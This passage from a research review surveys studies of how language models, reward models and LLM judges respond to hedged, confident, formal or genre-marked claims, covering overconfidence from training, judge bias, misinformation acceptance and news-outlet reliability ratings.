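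The paragraphs also came from FARM and used logical argument, appeals to credible sources or appeals to emotion. The table shows how often models switched, before and after tuning, when the user supplied the paragraph in a separate message. Each figure is an average over three sets of questions.

| Model | Credible sources | Logic | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5% → 74.2% | 54.1% → 70.6% | 31.0% → 64.3% |
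| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% → 84.0% | 50.3% → 80.9% | 37.4% → 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% → 77.2% | 54.5% → 70.7% | 50.5% → 64.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% → 81.2% | 55.9% → 77.1% | 36.8% → 71.1% |

Before tuning, every model was more easily misled by appeals to credible sources than by appeals to emotion, with gaps of 15 to 29 points. After tuning, the models were easier to mislead with every style of argument, but the gaps shrank to 6 to 13 points. Han and colleagues attribute the greater susceptibility to the weight tuned models give to whatever a user says. A model that defers to the user may be less affected by the style of the user's argument.

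The comparison is limited as evidence about style because an appeal to an expert differs from an emotional appeal in content as well as tone, and gaps tend to shrink as rates approach 100%. All the paragraphs argued for falsehoods, so the figures can't show whether the tuned models also became more willing to accept true claims. Similarly, a warning that Han and colleagues added to the prompt cut GPT-4o's rate of switching by 69% on one set of questions, but the model might have dismissed correct documents just as readily.

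None of these studies compares a language model's verdicts on true and false claims in contrasting styles before and after fine-tuning. *MANTIS* comes close with its before-and-after results for news articles, but the rewritten articles kept the same degree of certainty. Kanaan and colleagues already have most of what this comparison needs, including models from before and after training, paired notices and a way to add scam cues. They would still have to add the cues to the genuine notices too, and run both versions of every notice through the fine-tuned models.

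## How reward models and automated judges score hedged and confident answers

Truthfulness training can also teach a preference for confident wording through the model that scores the answers. This scorer may be a reward model or an LLM judge, which is an ordinary language model prompted to grade other models' answers. If it gives hedged answers lower scores, training rewards the model for hedging less, even though nobody wrote a rule against hedging.

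Many reward models and automated judges give hedged answers lower scores, and there is some evidence that this makes the models trained on those scores sound more confident. That doesn't necessarily mean those models rate other people's hedged claims as less likely to be true.

### How a scorer's preference reaches the model

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out the standard procedure. It starts from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂. The reward model gives every answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

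P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model scores two answers, and the first score minus the second determines the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators tended to reject hedged answers, for whatever reason, the model can fit their choices better by lowering scores for hedges.

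The language model then writes answers to new prompts, and training changes it to increase

average reward − β · (distance from the original model)

The second term keeps the model close to the original, and β sets how strongly it does so. Under the model that does best on this objective, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott", the reward model takes off one point for "I think", and β is 0.5. The odds of the hedged version are then multiplied by e^(−2), or about 0.14, and its share of the two falls from 50% to 12%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

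Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the pairs are biased against hedges, the language model can learn that bias.

### Preference data and early reward models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against hedging in four datasets used to train an open-source reward model from OpenAssistant. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so annotators seem to have favoured plain statements over emphatic ones. These counts can't show that annotators disliked hedging itself, because the hedged answers may also have been less accurate.

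The reward model showed a much larger gap. Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means a 99.7% chance that people would prefer the plain reply. The replies were only openings such as "I think it's", with no city after them, so the gap may differ for complete answers.

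Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The original GPT-3 and Llama 2 models produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did the opposite. This fits the indirect route, but RLHF changes much else about a model.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the dataset marked that answer as the worse of two different answers.

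They then built a corrected reward model by fine-tuning an existing one to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. They trained Llama-3-8B by reinforcement learning once with the ordinary reward model and once with the corrected one, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy), followed by the AUC, which here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

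| Llama-3-8B | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.3%, 0.61 | 20.8%, 0.59 | 46.1%, 0.55 |
| Ordinary reward model | 9.6%, 0.50 | 22.2%, 0.51 | 54.8%, 0.52 |
| Corrected reward model | 2.7%, 0.61 | 12.1%, 0.56 | 39.9%, 0.58 |

After training with the ordinary reward model, the model's stated confidence said almost nothing about whether it was right. The two runs differed only in the reward model, so this is good evidence that a model can pick up a preference for confidence from the scorer used to train it. The effect seems to depend on the training prompts, because when none of them asked for a confidence score, training with the ordinary reward model lowered the calibration error on all three tests. The experiment also measured numerical scores, and a model might learn something different about words like "perhaps".

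### Judges that already have the answer

LLM judges often grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, so hedging should not affect whether they mark it correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of this.

The question-answering part of EMBER uses 2,000 answers to factual questions that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave and people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each answer by adding epistemic markers, expressions of how sure the speaker is. One version had a strong marker, such as "I am confident that", and the other had a weak one, such as "I'm not sure". The markers came from the 20 strong and 20 weak ones that language models use most, in proportion to how often models use each one. People then checked the new versions and made them sound more natural.

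The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, compare plain answers with hedged ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (strong, plain, hedged) | Wrong answers accepted (strong, plain, hedged) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90%, 95%, 48% | 38%, 53%, 13% | 1.57 → 1.08 | −0.86 → +0.60 |
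| Llama-3-70B | 94%, 95%, 92% | 26%, 32%, 24% | 2.09 → 2.10 | −0.58 → −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78%, 83%, 77% | 9%, 15%, 10% | 1.99 → 2.02 | +0.06 → +0.26 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 87%, 87%, 89% | 9%, 8%, 12% | 2.49 → 2.40 | +0.14 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 91%, 93%, 74% | 17%, 18%, 11% | 2.37 → 1.84 | −0.27 → +0.29 |

Hedging made four of the five judges stricter about both right and wrong answers, and made GPT-4-turbo slightly more lenient. It also made Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d', which hardly changed for the other three. Strong markers had much smaller effects, and where they mattered they usually made the judges stricter too. So these judges favored plain statements over emphatic ones, as the annotators in Zhou and colleagues' datasets did. The effects were smaller on New Bing's answers, where hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers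 from 89% to 82%.

Some of the weak markers resemble refusals. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor. A judge might reject this answer because it misclassifies it as a refusal, rather than because it penalizes the hedged tone.

People didn't make this mistake. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 of the answers with the reference available. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and strong versions and 87.0% on the hedged one. People do use hedges to decide whether to trust an answer when they have no other information. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, participants saw only the opening of a reply about an obscure capital city. They relied on plain and emphatic openings about 90% of the time, and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones.

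The other part of EMBER gives the judge a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions and asks which is right. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when only the right one was hedged, and 96.2% when only the wrong one was hedged. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. Hedging both responses barely changed either judge's accuracy, so the bias matters most when one model hedges and its competitor doesn't. In a separate comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's responses to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. That fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses.

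### Newer reward models and judges

The judges in EMBER are all obsolete, so its scores are a poor guide to how current judges behave. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models, four of which were near the top of a public ranking at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

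When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the reward models' accuracy was 22.6 percentage points lower on average than when both were plain. Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged each model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score:

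new activation = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the original activation and p is the hedging direction, scaled to length 1. The table shows the fall in accuracy before and after this correction. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge, and the table also shows how often each model did this on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Hedged version of a wrong answer preferred |
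|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 points | 38% → 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 points | 3% → 83% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 points | 6% → 70% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 points | 28% → 80% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 points | 2% → 47% |

The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy. But it often did little better than guessing on plain answers, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The newer, more capable reward models were more biased in this test.

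Skywork-Llama-8B preferred plain answers to hedged ones about equally often whether or not it could identify the right answer. On MMLU questions where it scored the right answer above the wrong one, it preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% on questions it got wrong. The difference should be larger for a model that relied on hedges only when it didn't know the answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B showed a larger difference on one set of questions, preferring the plain version 85% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 24% when it didn't.

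The hedge in this experiment is also unusually heavy, since it expresses doubt twice. A single "probably" might cost an answer much less.

Recent LLM judges are still easy to sway by other means. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged the verdicts of nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks. The models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts in response to fixed objections, and the changes almost always made them less accurate overall. The researchers tested pressure rather than hedging, so their results are only weak evidence that these judges would also penalise hedges.

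### How much a hedge should count

A scorer that can't check an answer has some reason to trust it less if it is hedged. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models were free to hedge, and when they did, with phrases like "I think" or "might", their answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% when they didn't.

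Hedging still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.56). The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. When a question lacked its key detail, they asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered these questions wrongly, they didn't hedge significantly more often than when they answered the full questions wrongly (27.3% against 22.3%).

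These error rates give a rough idea of how large a fair penalty would be. Take a hedged answer and an unhedged one at random, and suppose exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the unhedged one are

(0.598 × 0.640) / (0.360 × 0.402) = 2.6

or 73%, which corresponds to a gap of about one point between reward scores. The gap that Zhou and colleagues measured was almost six points. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models and kinds of answer. It also assumes that the scorer knows nothing about the subject and that people prefer whichever answer is right. A scorer with a reference answer should apply no penalty at all when it judges correctness.

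A scorer may learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedged, but less from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "probably". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured the internal confidence of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by how consistently they gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, and calculated the average confidence behind each hedge on each of 11 datasets. For most models, the hedges ranked in a similar order from one dataset to another, but much of this agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. Without it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

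There is also a practical case for penalising hedges. A model that loses points for every false statement can protect its score by committing to nothing. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes this problem in training a model to caption images. A judge compares the caption with a reference caption, checks each difference against the image and counts the errors. A caption that calls an awning "possibly red or orange" is hard to prove wrong. The judge therefore treats a hedge as an error if the image is clear, and the reward also shrinks when a caption contains too many vague phrases:

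new reward = reward · e^(−k · max(0, n − f))

Here n is the number of vague phrases, f is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the caption's length, and k sets the strength of the penalty. If k were 0.1, exceeding f by five phrases would cut the reward by 39%.

The formula counts hedging phrases, so a model that accurately describes a blurry photograph could lose reward for being careful. The judge's rule reduces this risk by allowing hedges when the image is unclear. A similar formula in truthfulness training would be harder to justify for medical or scientific answers, which often need many hedges to be accurate.

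### Correcting the scores

Some remedies try to make reward models less sensitive to style in general. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred answer in each training pair to neutralise features such as formatting, length and tone while keeping its main content. If the edit greatly changes the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, the model was probably relying on style, and the pair gets less weight in training. The method recomputes the weights during training, because fixing them in advance produced a worse reward model than ordinary training did.

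This raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features tend to favour the wrong answer, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model only rose to chance level. These scores don't isolate the effect of hedges. Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, instead penalises a reward model during training if its scores correlate with measured features such as length or tone.

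Training a reward model to accept hedges could also lead it to reward needless ones. A similar overcorrection has happened with length. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers selected training data to prevent this, and Fein and colleagues found that some newer models penalise length. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a concise right answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, but scored a longer version of the right answer above the wrong one only 56% of the time.

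Calibration rewards avoid this by paying a model for expressing the right amount of confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 70% confidence, 0.40 when it states 100% and 0 when it states 0%. A model whose chance of being right is p gets its highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of q = p. Its reward therefore rises when its stated confidence is closer to its chance of being right, and also when it is right more often. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses a similar penalty and adds a separate reward for saying "I don't know", based on how reliable the model's other answers to the same question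 are.

This kind of reward requires someone to know the right answer. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that this is usually impossible for open-ended questions and suggests using agreement among several answers or models instead. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, agreement would reward it for being confidently wrong.

### From scoring answers to judging other people's claims

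This evidence concerns either how a scorer grades answers or how a trained model expresses confidence in its own answers. To establish the indirect route, researchers would have to show that a model trained by a biased scorer then gives more false verdicts on hedged claims from other people. Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether language models pick up their reward models' biases. Leng and colleagues found that the reward model affected the trained model, but only in the confidence it states in its own answers.

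The closest evidence comes from job interviews. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) had seven language models grade candidates' answers to 100 interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer had a hedged and a confident version with the same content. The hedged versions averaged 2.61 points and the confident ones 3.28, and every model favoured the confident versions. So these models mark down hedging in text they treat as someone else's. But an employer may reasonably value a confident manner, so a lower grade for an answer doesn't mean the model judged it false. The study also didn't test the same models before RLHF, so the bias could have come from pretraining.

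The preference against hedging might carry over to how a model judges claims, because training that makes it less likely to write "I think" could weaken its general association between hedged statements and good ones. But when the model judges a claim, it writes a verdict such as "true" or "false", and training on the style of its answers does not directly train it to change that verdict. It might learn to hedge less and still understand other people's hedges as well as before.

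If a developer uses a reward model to filter claims, or an LLM judge to mark people's answers, a penalty for hedging directly makes the scorer reject some correct claims or answers because they are hedged, regardless of how the penalty affects the models the developer trains.

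## Tests that change the wording or genre of a claim and keep its content

A rewording test gives a model the same claim in several styles and compares its verdicts. Researchers have mostly run these tests on existing models without training them further, so the results can't show what truthfulness training does. The tests have also made clear that it is hard to change only a claim's style. A more formal version may be shorter, name a source or make a slightly different claim, and any of these can change the verdict.

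### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) introduced EoBench, a test with 65,778 false statements, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and replaced each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as London as the capital of France. They left out questions with several right answers, such as Benjamin Franklin's occupation, because a new answer might not contradict the old one. They then used templates to put each false statement into 19 forms.

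| What varies | Forms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Plain statement, background assumption, supposition, counterfactual, conditional, command, question | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
| Source | Authority, another person's belief, hearsay | "I've heard that London is the capital of France." |
| Certainty | Strong, weak | "The capital of France might be London." |
| Tone | Formal, informal, poetic, social media, child-directed, emotional, sarcastic | "London's totally France's capital, duh." |

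The model reads one statement and then answers two questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" If it answers "no" and then "yes", it has followed the statement. If it answers "yes" and then "no", it has kept to what it learned in training. Du and colleagues ask both questions because some models favour the answer "no". They score each model by its

context-following rate = C / (C + M)

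where C is the number of statements the model followed and M is the number on which it kept to its memory. A model that follows 60 statements out of 100, keeps to its memory on 20 and gives inconsistent answers on the other 20 has a rate of 60/80, or 75%.

Du and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Llama 3 (2024), Gemma 3 (2025) and Qwen3 (2025) families. They scored each model only on the facts it got right when it saw no false statement, and excluded two models that got fewer than 10% right. For each of the other 16 models, they ranked the 19 forms by how often the model followed a false statement in that form. They then checked whether the average ranks differed from those of a random ordering.

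Six forms persuaded the models more than average: child-directed wording, commands, formal wording, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four persuaded them less: counterfactuals, other people's beliefs, weak certainty and questions. The remaining nine, including strong certainty ("definitely"), informal wording and the style of social media posts, showed no significant difference.

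Formal wording made falsehoods more persuasive, but casual wording didn't make them significantly less persuasive. One of the most persuasive forms produced sentences like "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London", so the models didn't simply prefer serious prose. The ranks show which forms did better but not by how much, so some differences may be small.

In EoBench, wording affected how often models abandoned the right answer, even though the results counted only questions the models could answer correctly. In theory, a model should rely most on style when it has no information about a claim.

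### Forms that also change the meaning

Many of EoBench's 19 forms change what the sentence claims. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true even though London isn't the capital, so a model that still relies on what it learned in training has interpreted the sentence correctly. "The capital of France might be London" makes a weaker claim than the plain version. EoBench is therefore only weak evidence that models discount hedged claims because of their style.

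Some of the persuasive forms may work because they contain instructions. A supposition is a request to accept something for the sake of argument, and "Remember that London is the capital of France" is an order. One of the emotional examples also begins with an order, "Just accept". A model that answers "London" after such a sentence may be following the instruction without treating the claim as more credible.

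In EoBench, the changes in tone come closest to changing only a claim's style, although sarcasm reverses its meaning. The results for formal wording are the benchmark's best evidence of a preference for style, because formal wording doesn't give the model an instruction or a new reason to believe the claim.

EoBench contains no true statements, so it can't show whether formal wording makes models worse at telling truth from falsehood or just more likely to accept any statement. Testing this would require true statements that the model doesn't already believe. The facts that Du and colleagues excluded because a model got them wrong might work.

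### Instruction tuning and model size

Du and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned models usually followed false statements less often than the untuned ones, or about as often. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, which followed them 18.1% more after tuning.

For two Llama models and one Gemma model, tuning reduced the following rate most for statements that express a degree of certainty. The figure combines "definitely" with "might", so it doesn't show whether the tuned models became warier of confident claims, hedged claims or both.

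Han and colleagues found the opposite overall effect in one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, which was much easier to persuade of a wrong answer after instruction tuning. They used paragraphs that argue for the wrong answer, while EoBench uses single sentences, most of which give no reasons. A tuned model may resist a bare assertion but defer to a user who gives an argument. Because the results conflict, neither study supports a general rule about whether this kind of training makes models more credulous.

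Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false statements less often than smaller ones. The tuned Qwen models followed most statements at every size, except those that vary the source. In several families, the differences between grammar, source, certainty and tone grew with size. This may be partly because the smallest models had little room for differences. For example, the tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters followed almost every statement, whatever its form. Larger models were still sensitive to wording, which agrees with the results for prompted models in *MANTIS*.

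### Choosing between two documents

In EoBench, a false statement conflicts with the model's memory. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used texts that contradicted each other. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether unlimited vacation time benefits employees, and searched the web for pages supporting each answer. The model being tested read one extract supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then answered using only those texts. The extracts averaged 365 words.

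Wan, Wallace and Klein measured how convincing an extract was by its

win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the extract's answer / all comparisons with that extract

Each comparison runs in both orders, because the order of the texts can affect the answer. An extract with five opposing extracts is therefore in ten comparisons, and if the model gives the extract's answer in seven of them, the extract's win rate is 70%. The win rate doesn't measure accuracy, since many of the questions have no agreed answer.

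The models were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.5, WizardLM 1.2, Claude Instant and GPT-4, all from 2023. An extract's reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary had no clear relation to its win rate. Extracts that closely matched the question won much more often for every model except GPT-4, but the GPT-4 analysis had only 38 extracts and might have missed the effect.

Wan, Wallace and Klein then edited the extracts that support "yes", mostly with Claude Instant. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of an extract. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the text more confident, technical or objective either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Making the text more relevant to the question raised the win rate substantially. One such edit only added an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question.

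"What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?" concludes that models largely ignore stylistic features that people consider important. But some of the paper's edits changed more than style. In one example, the original passage describes landlines as "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advises readers to use them to check strange requests. The "objective" version says only that landlines "may offer more secure communication" and omits the advice. The edit changed the tone and also weakened the argument, so either change could explain a fall in the win rate.

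The rewrites also made the extracts slightly less relevant. The longest phrase shared with the question averaged 2.41 words in versions that only added an author's contact details, compared with 2.17 in the confident versions, 2.15 in the objective ones and 1.97 in the technical ones. Since relevance raised the win rate, this loss could have hidden a small benefit from style. One of the relevance edits also changed the content by adding a sentence that stated the answer outright.

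Wan, Wallace and Klein also asked the models to rate the credibility of each extract from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to which extracts won. A model's stated opinion of a text may therefore be a poor guide to whether it uses the text. Similarly, Kanaan and colleagues found that their scam cues lowered credibility ratings much more than they reduced harmful actions.

### True stories in a less respected genre

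Both of these tests measure how often a model accepts a false or disputed claim. To measure how often a model wrongly rejects claims, a test needs true material. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* uses real articles from GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, to test whether models reject true entertainment stories more often than true hard news about subjects such as crime and politics. Entertainment reporters often write in a vivid, emotional style that resembles some fake news.

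The four models came out between December 2025 and February 2026. Each read the text of an article, without search, and labelled it real or fake. The table shows how often they called real articles fake. The first two columns of figures cover 1,421 entertainment and 379 hard-news articles. The last column covers 50 entertainment articles before and after DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote them in the style of hard news.

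| Model | Entertainment | Hard news | Rewritten as hard news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10% → 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 22% → 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2% → 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% → 2% |

DeepSeek and GPT rejected real entertainment news significantly more often than real hard news. Claude and Gemini rejected almost nothing, but this could hide a bias, because a model with a very lenient threshold accepts both kinds of article even if it is stricter about one. A rough estimate using signal detection theory puts DeepSeek's threshold about 0.5 standard deviations stricter for entertainment than for hard news. The same difference would have raised Claude's false-rejection rate from 1.3% for hard news to about 4% for entertainment, but the entertainment rate was only 1.5%. Claude therefore seems to have less of this bias than DeepSeek,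 or none.

The study doesn't report how many fake articles Claude and Gemini caught, so their low false-rejection rates could come from accepting almost any article as real.

### Whether the style or the subject causes the rejections

The two groups of articles differ in both subject and style. DeepSeek sorted them into genres using instructions that described hard news as neutral in tone and entertainment news as exaggerated and emotional. The 50 rewrites were meant to change the style but keep the subject. If style caused the extra rejections, the models should have accepted more articles after rewriting.

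When given rewritten articles, DeepSeek accepted three that it had rejected in their original form and rejected three that it had accepted. GPT-5.2 corrected only two of its 11 errors and made seven new ones. It rejected both the original and rewritten versions of a story about legal filings involving the Kardashian family.

Nine changed verdicts are too few to show that rewriting made GPT-5.2 more likely to reject an article. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. The results are better evidence that style doesn't explain all of GPT-5.2's extra rejections. Its false-rejection rate on rewritten articles has a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 46%, so it is probably well above the 12.1% rate for hard news.

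DeepSeek's interval, 4% to 21%, includes its rates for both genres, so the test can't show whether rewriting would remove the difference. DeepSeek also changed its verdict on 94 of 249 wrongly rejected articles (38%) when it judged them again with the same prompt. At that rate, even without rewriting, it would have changed its verdict on about two of the five articles it rejected in the rewriting test.

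The rewrites were also 40% shorter on average and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. Fewer names give a model less to compare with what it learned in training, so the loss could have cancelled a benefit from the change of style.

The models' explanations give some evidence that the errors had causes other than wording. Of 85 errors by DeepSeek and GPT, 35 came with explanations that treated private matters, such as romances or illnesses, as impossible to verify, and 27 came with explanations that treated entertainment journalism as untrustworthy. Six errors fit both descriptions, and 29 fit neither. One person sorted the explanations, and the explanations may not match the real causes of the verdicts. Still, doubts about private life would explain why a more sober style didn't help, since rewriting a story about a divorce doesn't change its subject.

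### Asking the model to be an expert

DeepSeek wrongly rejected fewer articles when the prompt described it as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and told it to judge only the article's specific claims. Of the 249 articles it had wrongly rejected, DeepSeek rejected 155 again with the original prompt. With the expert prompt, it accepted 77 of those 155.

The expert prompt doesn't seem to have made DeepSeek more lenient in general. On 347 fake entertainment articles, it caught 51.3% with the original prompt and 53.9% with the expert prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the results on real articles, this suggests that the expert prompt helped DeepSeek tell real articles from fake ones. But the test of real articles included only ones DeepSeek had already rejected, so it couldn't measure how many others DeepSeek would reject with the expert prompt.

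That omission matters because an instruction to focus on content doesn't guarantee better judgment, even when it names the problem directly. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.2, the expert prompt corrected three of the model's 33 errors but led it to reject seven real articles it had previously accepted. Reminding it that celebrity events are often verifiable corrected two errors and caused eight. Telling it to start by identifying the factual claims corrected none and caused three.

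### False medical advice in hospital notes and online posts

In a study for *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on false medical claims in different settings. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, doctors added one false recommendation to each note in a set of real hospital discharge notes. They also selected 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 public forum posts, and checked a third set, made up of invented clinical cases. The basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information.

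The models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in the hospital notes and 8.9% of those in the Reddit posts (Dennstädt, *Medical False Statements*). Across all the material, they accepted about 32% (Reuters, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). One false claim advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, says in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that what matters to the models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

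The notes and posts contained different false claims, so comparing them doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Doctors invented the false recommendations in the notes, and advice like drinking cold milk sounds harmless. The false claims in the posts were rumours already in circulation, such as one about the medical use of rectal garlic, and models may have seen corrections of them in training. A false sentence is also harder to notice in a long, otherwise accurate note. To isolate the effect of genre, researchers would need to put the advice about milk in a Reddit post and the claim about garlic in a discharge note.

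In another part of the study, the researchers did keep the claims fixed, and presented each one with ten kinds of faulty argument. When the prompt added that many people supported the claim, acceptance fell from about a third to about an eighth. Acceptance rose when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the claim, or that ignoring the claim could have serious medical consequences. Most of the other arguments lowered acceptance or made little difference.

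These additions change the evidence as well as the style. A doctor's genuine endorsement is a reason to believe a medical claim, although a model cannot check an unnamed doctor. An appeal to popularity is a much weaker reason, but it should hardly make a claim less likely to be true. The models may have recognised such appeals as common in misinformation, or the faulty argument may have prompted them to look harder for errors. These rates cover only false claims, so acceptance could also have fallen because the models became more suspicious of every claim, true or false.

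The endorsement had little effect on the social media claims. It may help only when a claim already seems plausible, which would fit the view that models combine such cues with what they know.

Models with more than 30 billion parameters usually accepted fewer than 25% of the false claims, while those with fewer than 10 billion accepted over 45% on average. GPT-4o (2024) accepted 10.6%, and Gemma-3-4b (2025) accepted over 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

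### Judging the publisher

A model can also judge a text by where it comes from. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025 label 2,286 news outlets as reliable or unreliable based on the text of their home pages. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate outlets for accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

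The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but some also labelled many reliable ones unreliable. GPT-4o mini (2024) did this to 32% of the reliable outlets, and Llama 4 Maverick (2025) to 35%. The models made this error more often with reliable right-leaning outlets than with reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar language.

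Another result suggests the models relied heavily on reputation. When they saw only an outlet's web address, their labels still broadly agreed with NewsGuard's. Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) had an F1 of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the home page, and GPT-4o mini had 0.77 and 0.79. A web address contains almost no style, so the models must have used what they had learned about the outlets, or clues in the names.

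Relying on a source's reputation differs from judging by style. A model that distrusts a tabloid may have learned that it often publishes false stories, and might still distrust it if the tabloid began to write like a newspaper. A model can also use both, because a familiar style can suggest a publisher even when the text doesn't name one.

Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords that explained their labels. Terms such as "conspiracy" and the names of politicians were more common for unreliable outlets, while "local news" was more common for reliable ones. These are only correlations, because the researchers didn't reword any pages to test whether the language caused the labels.

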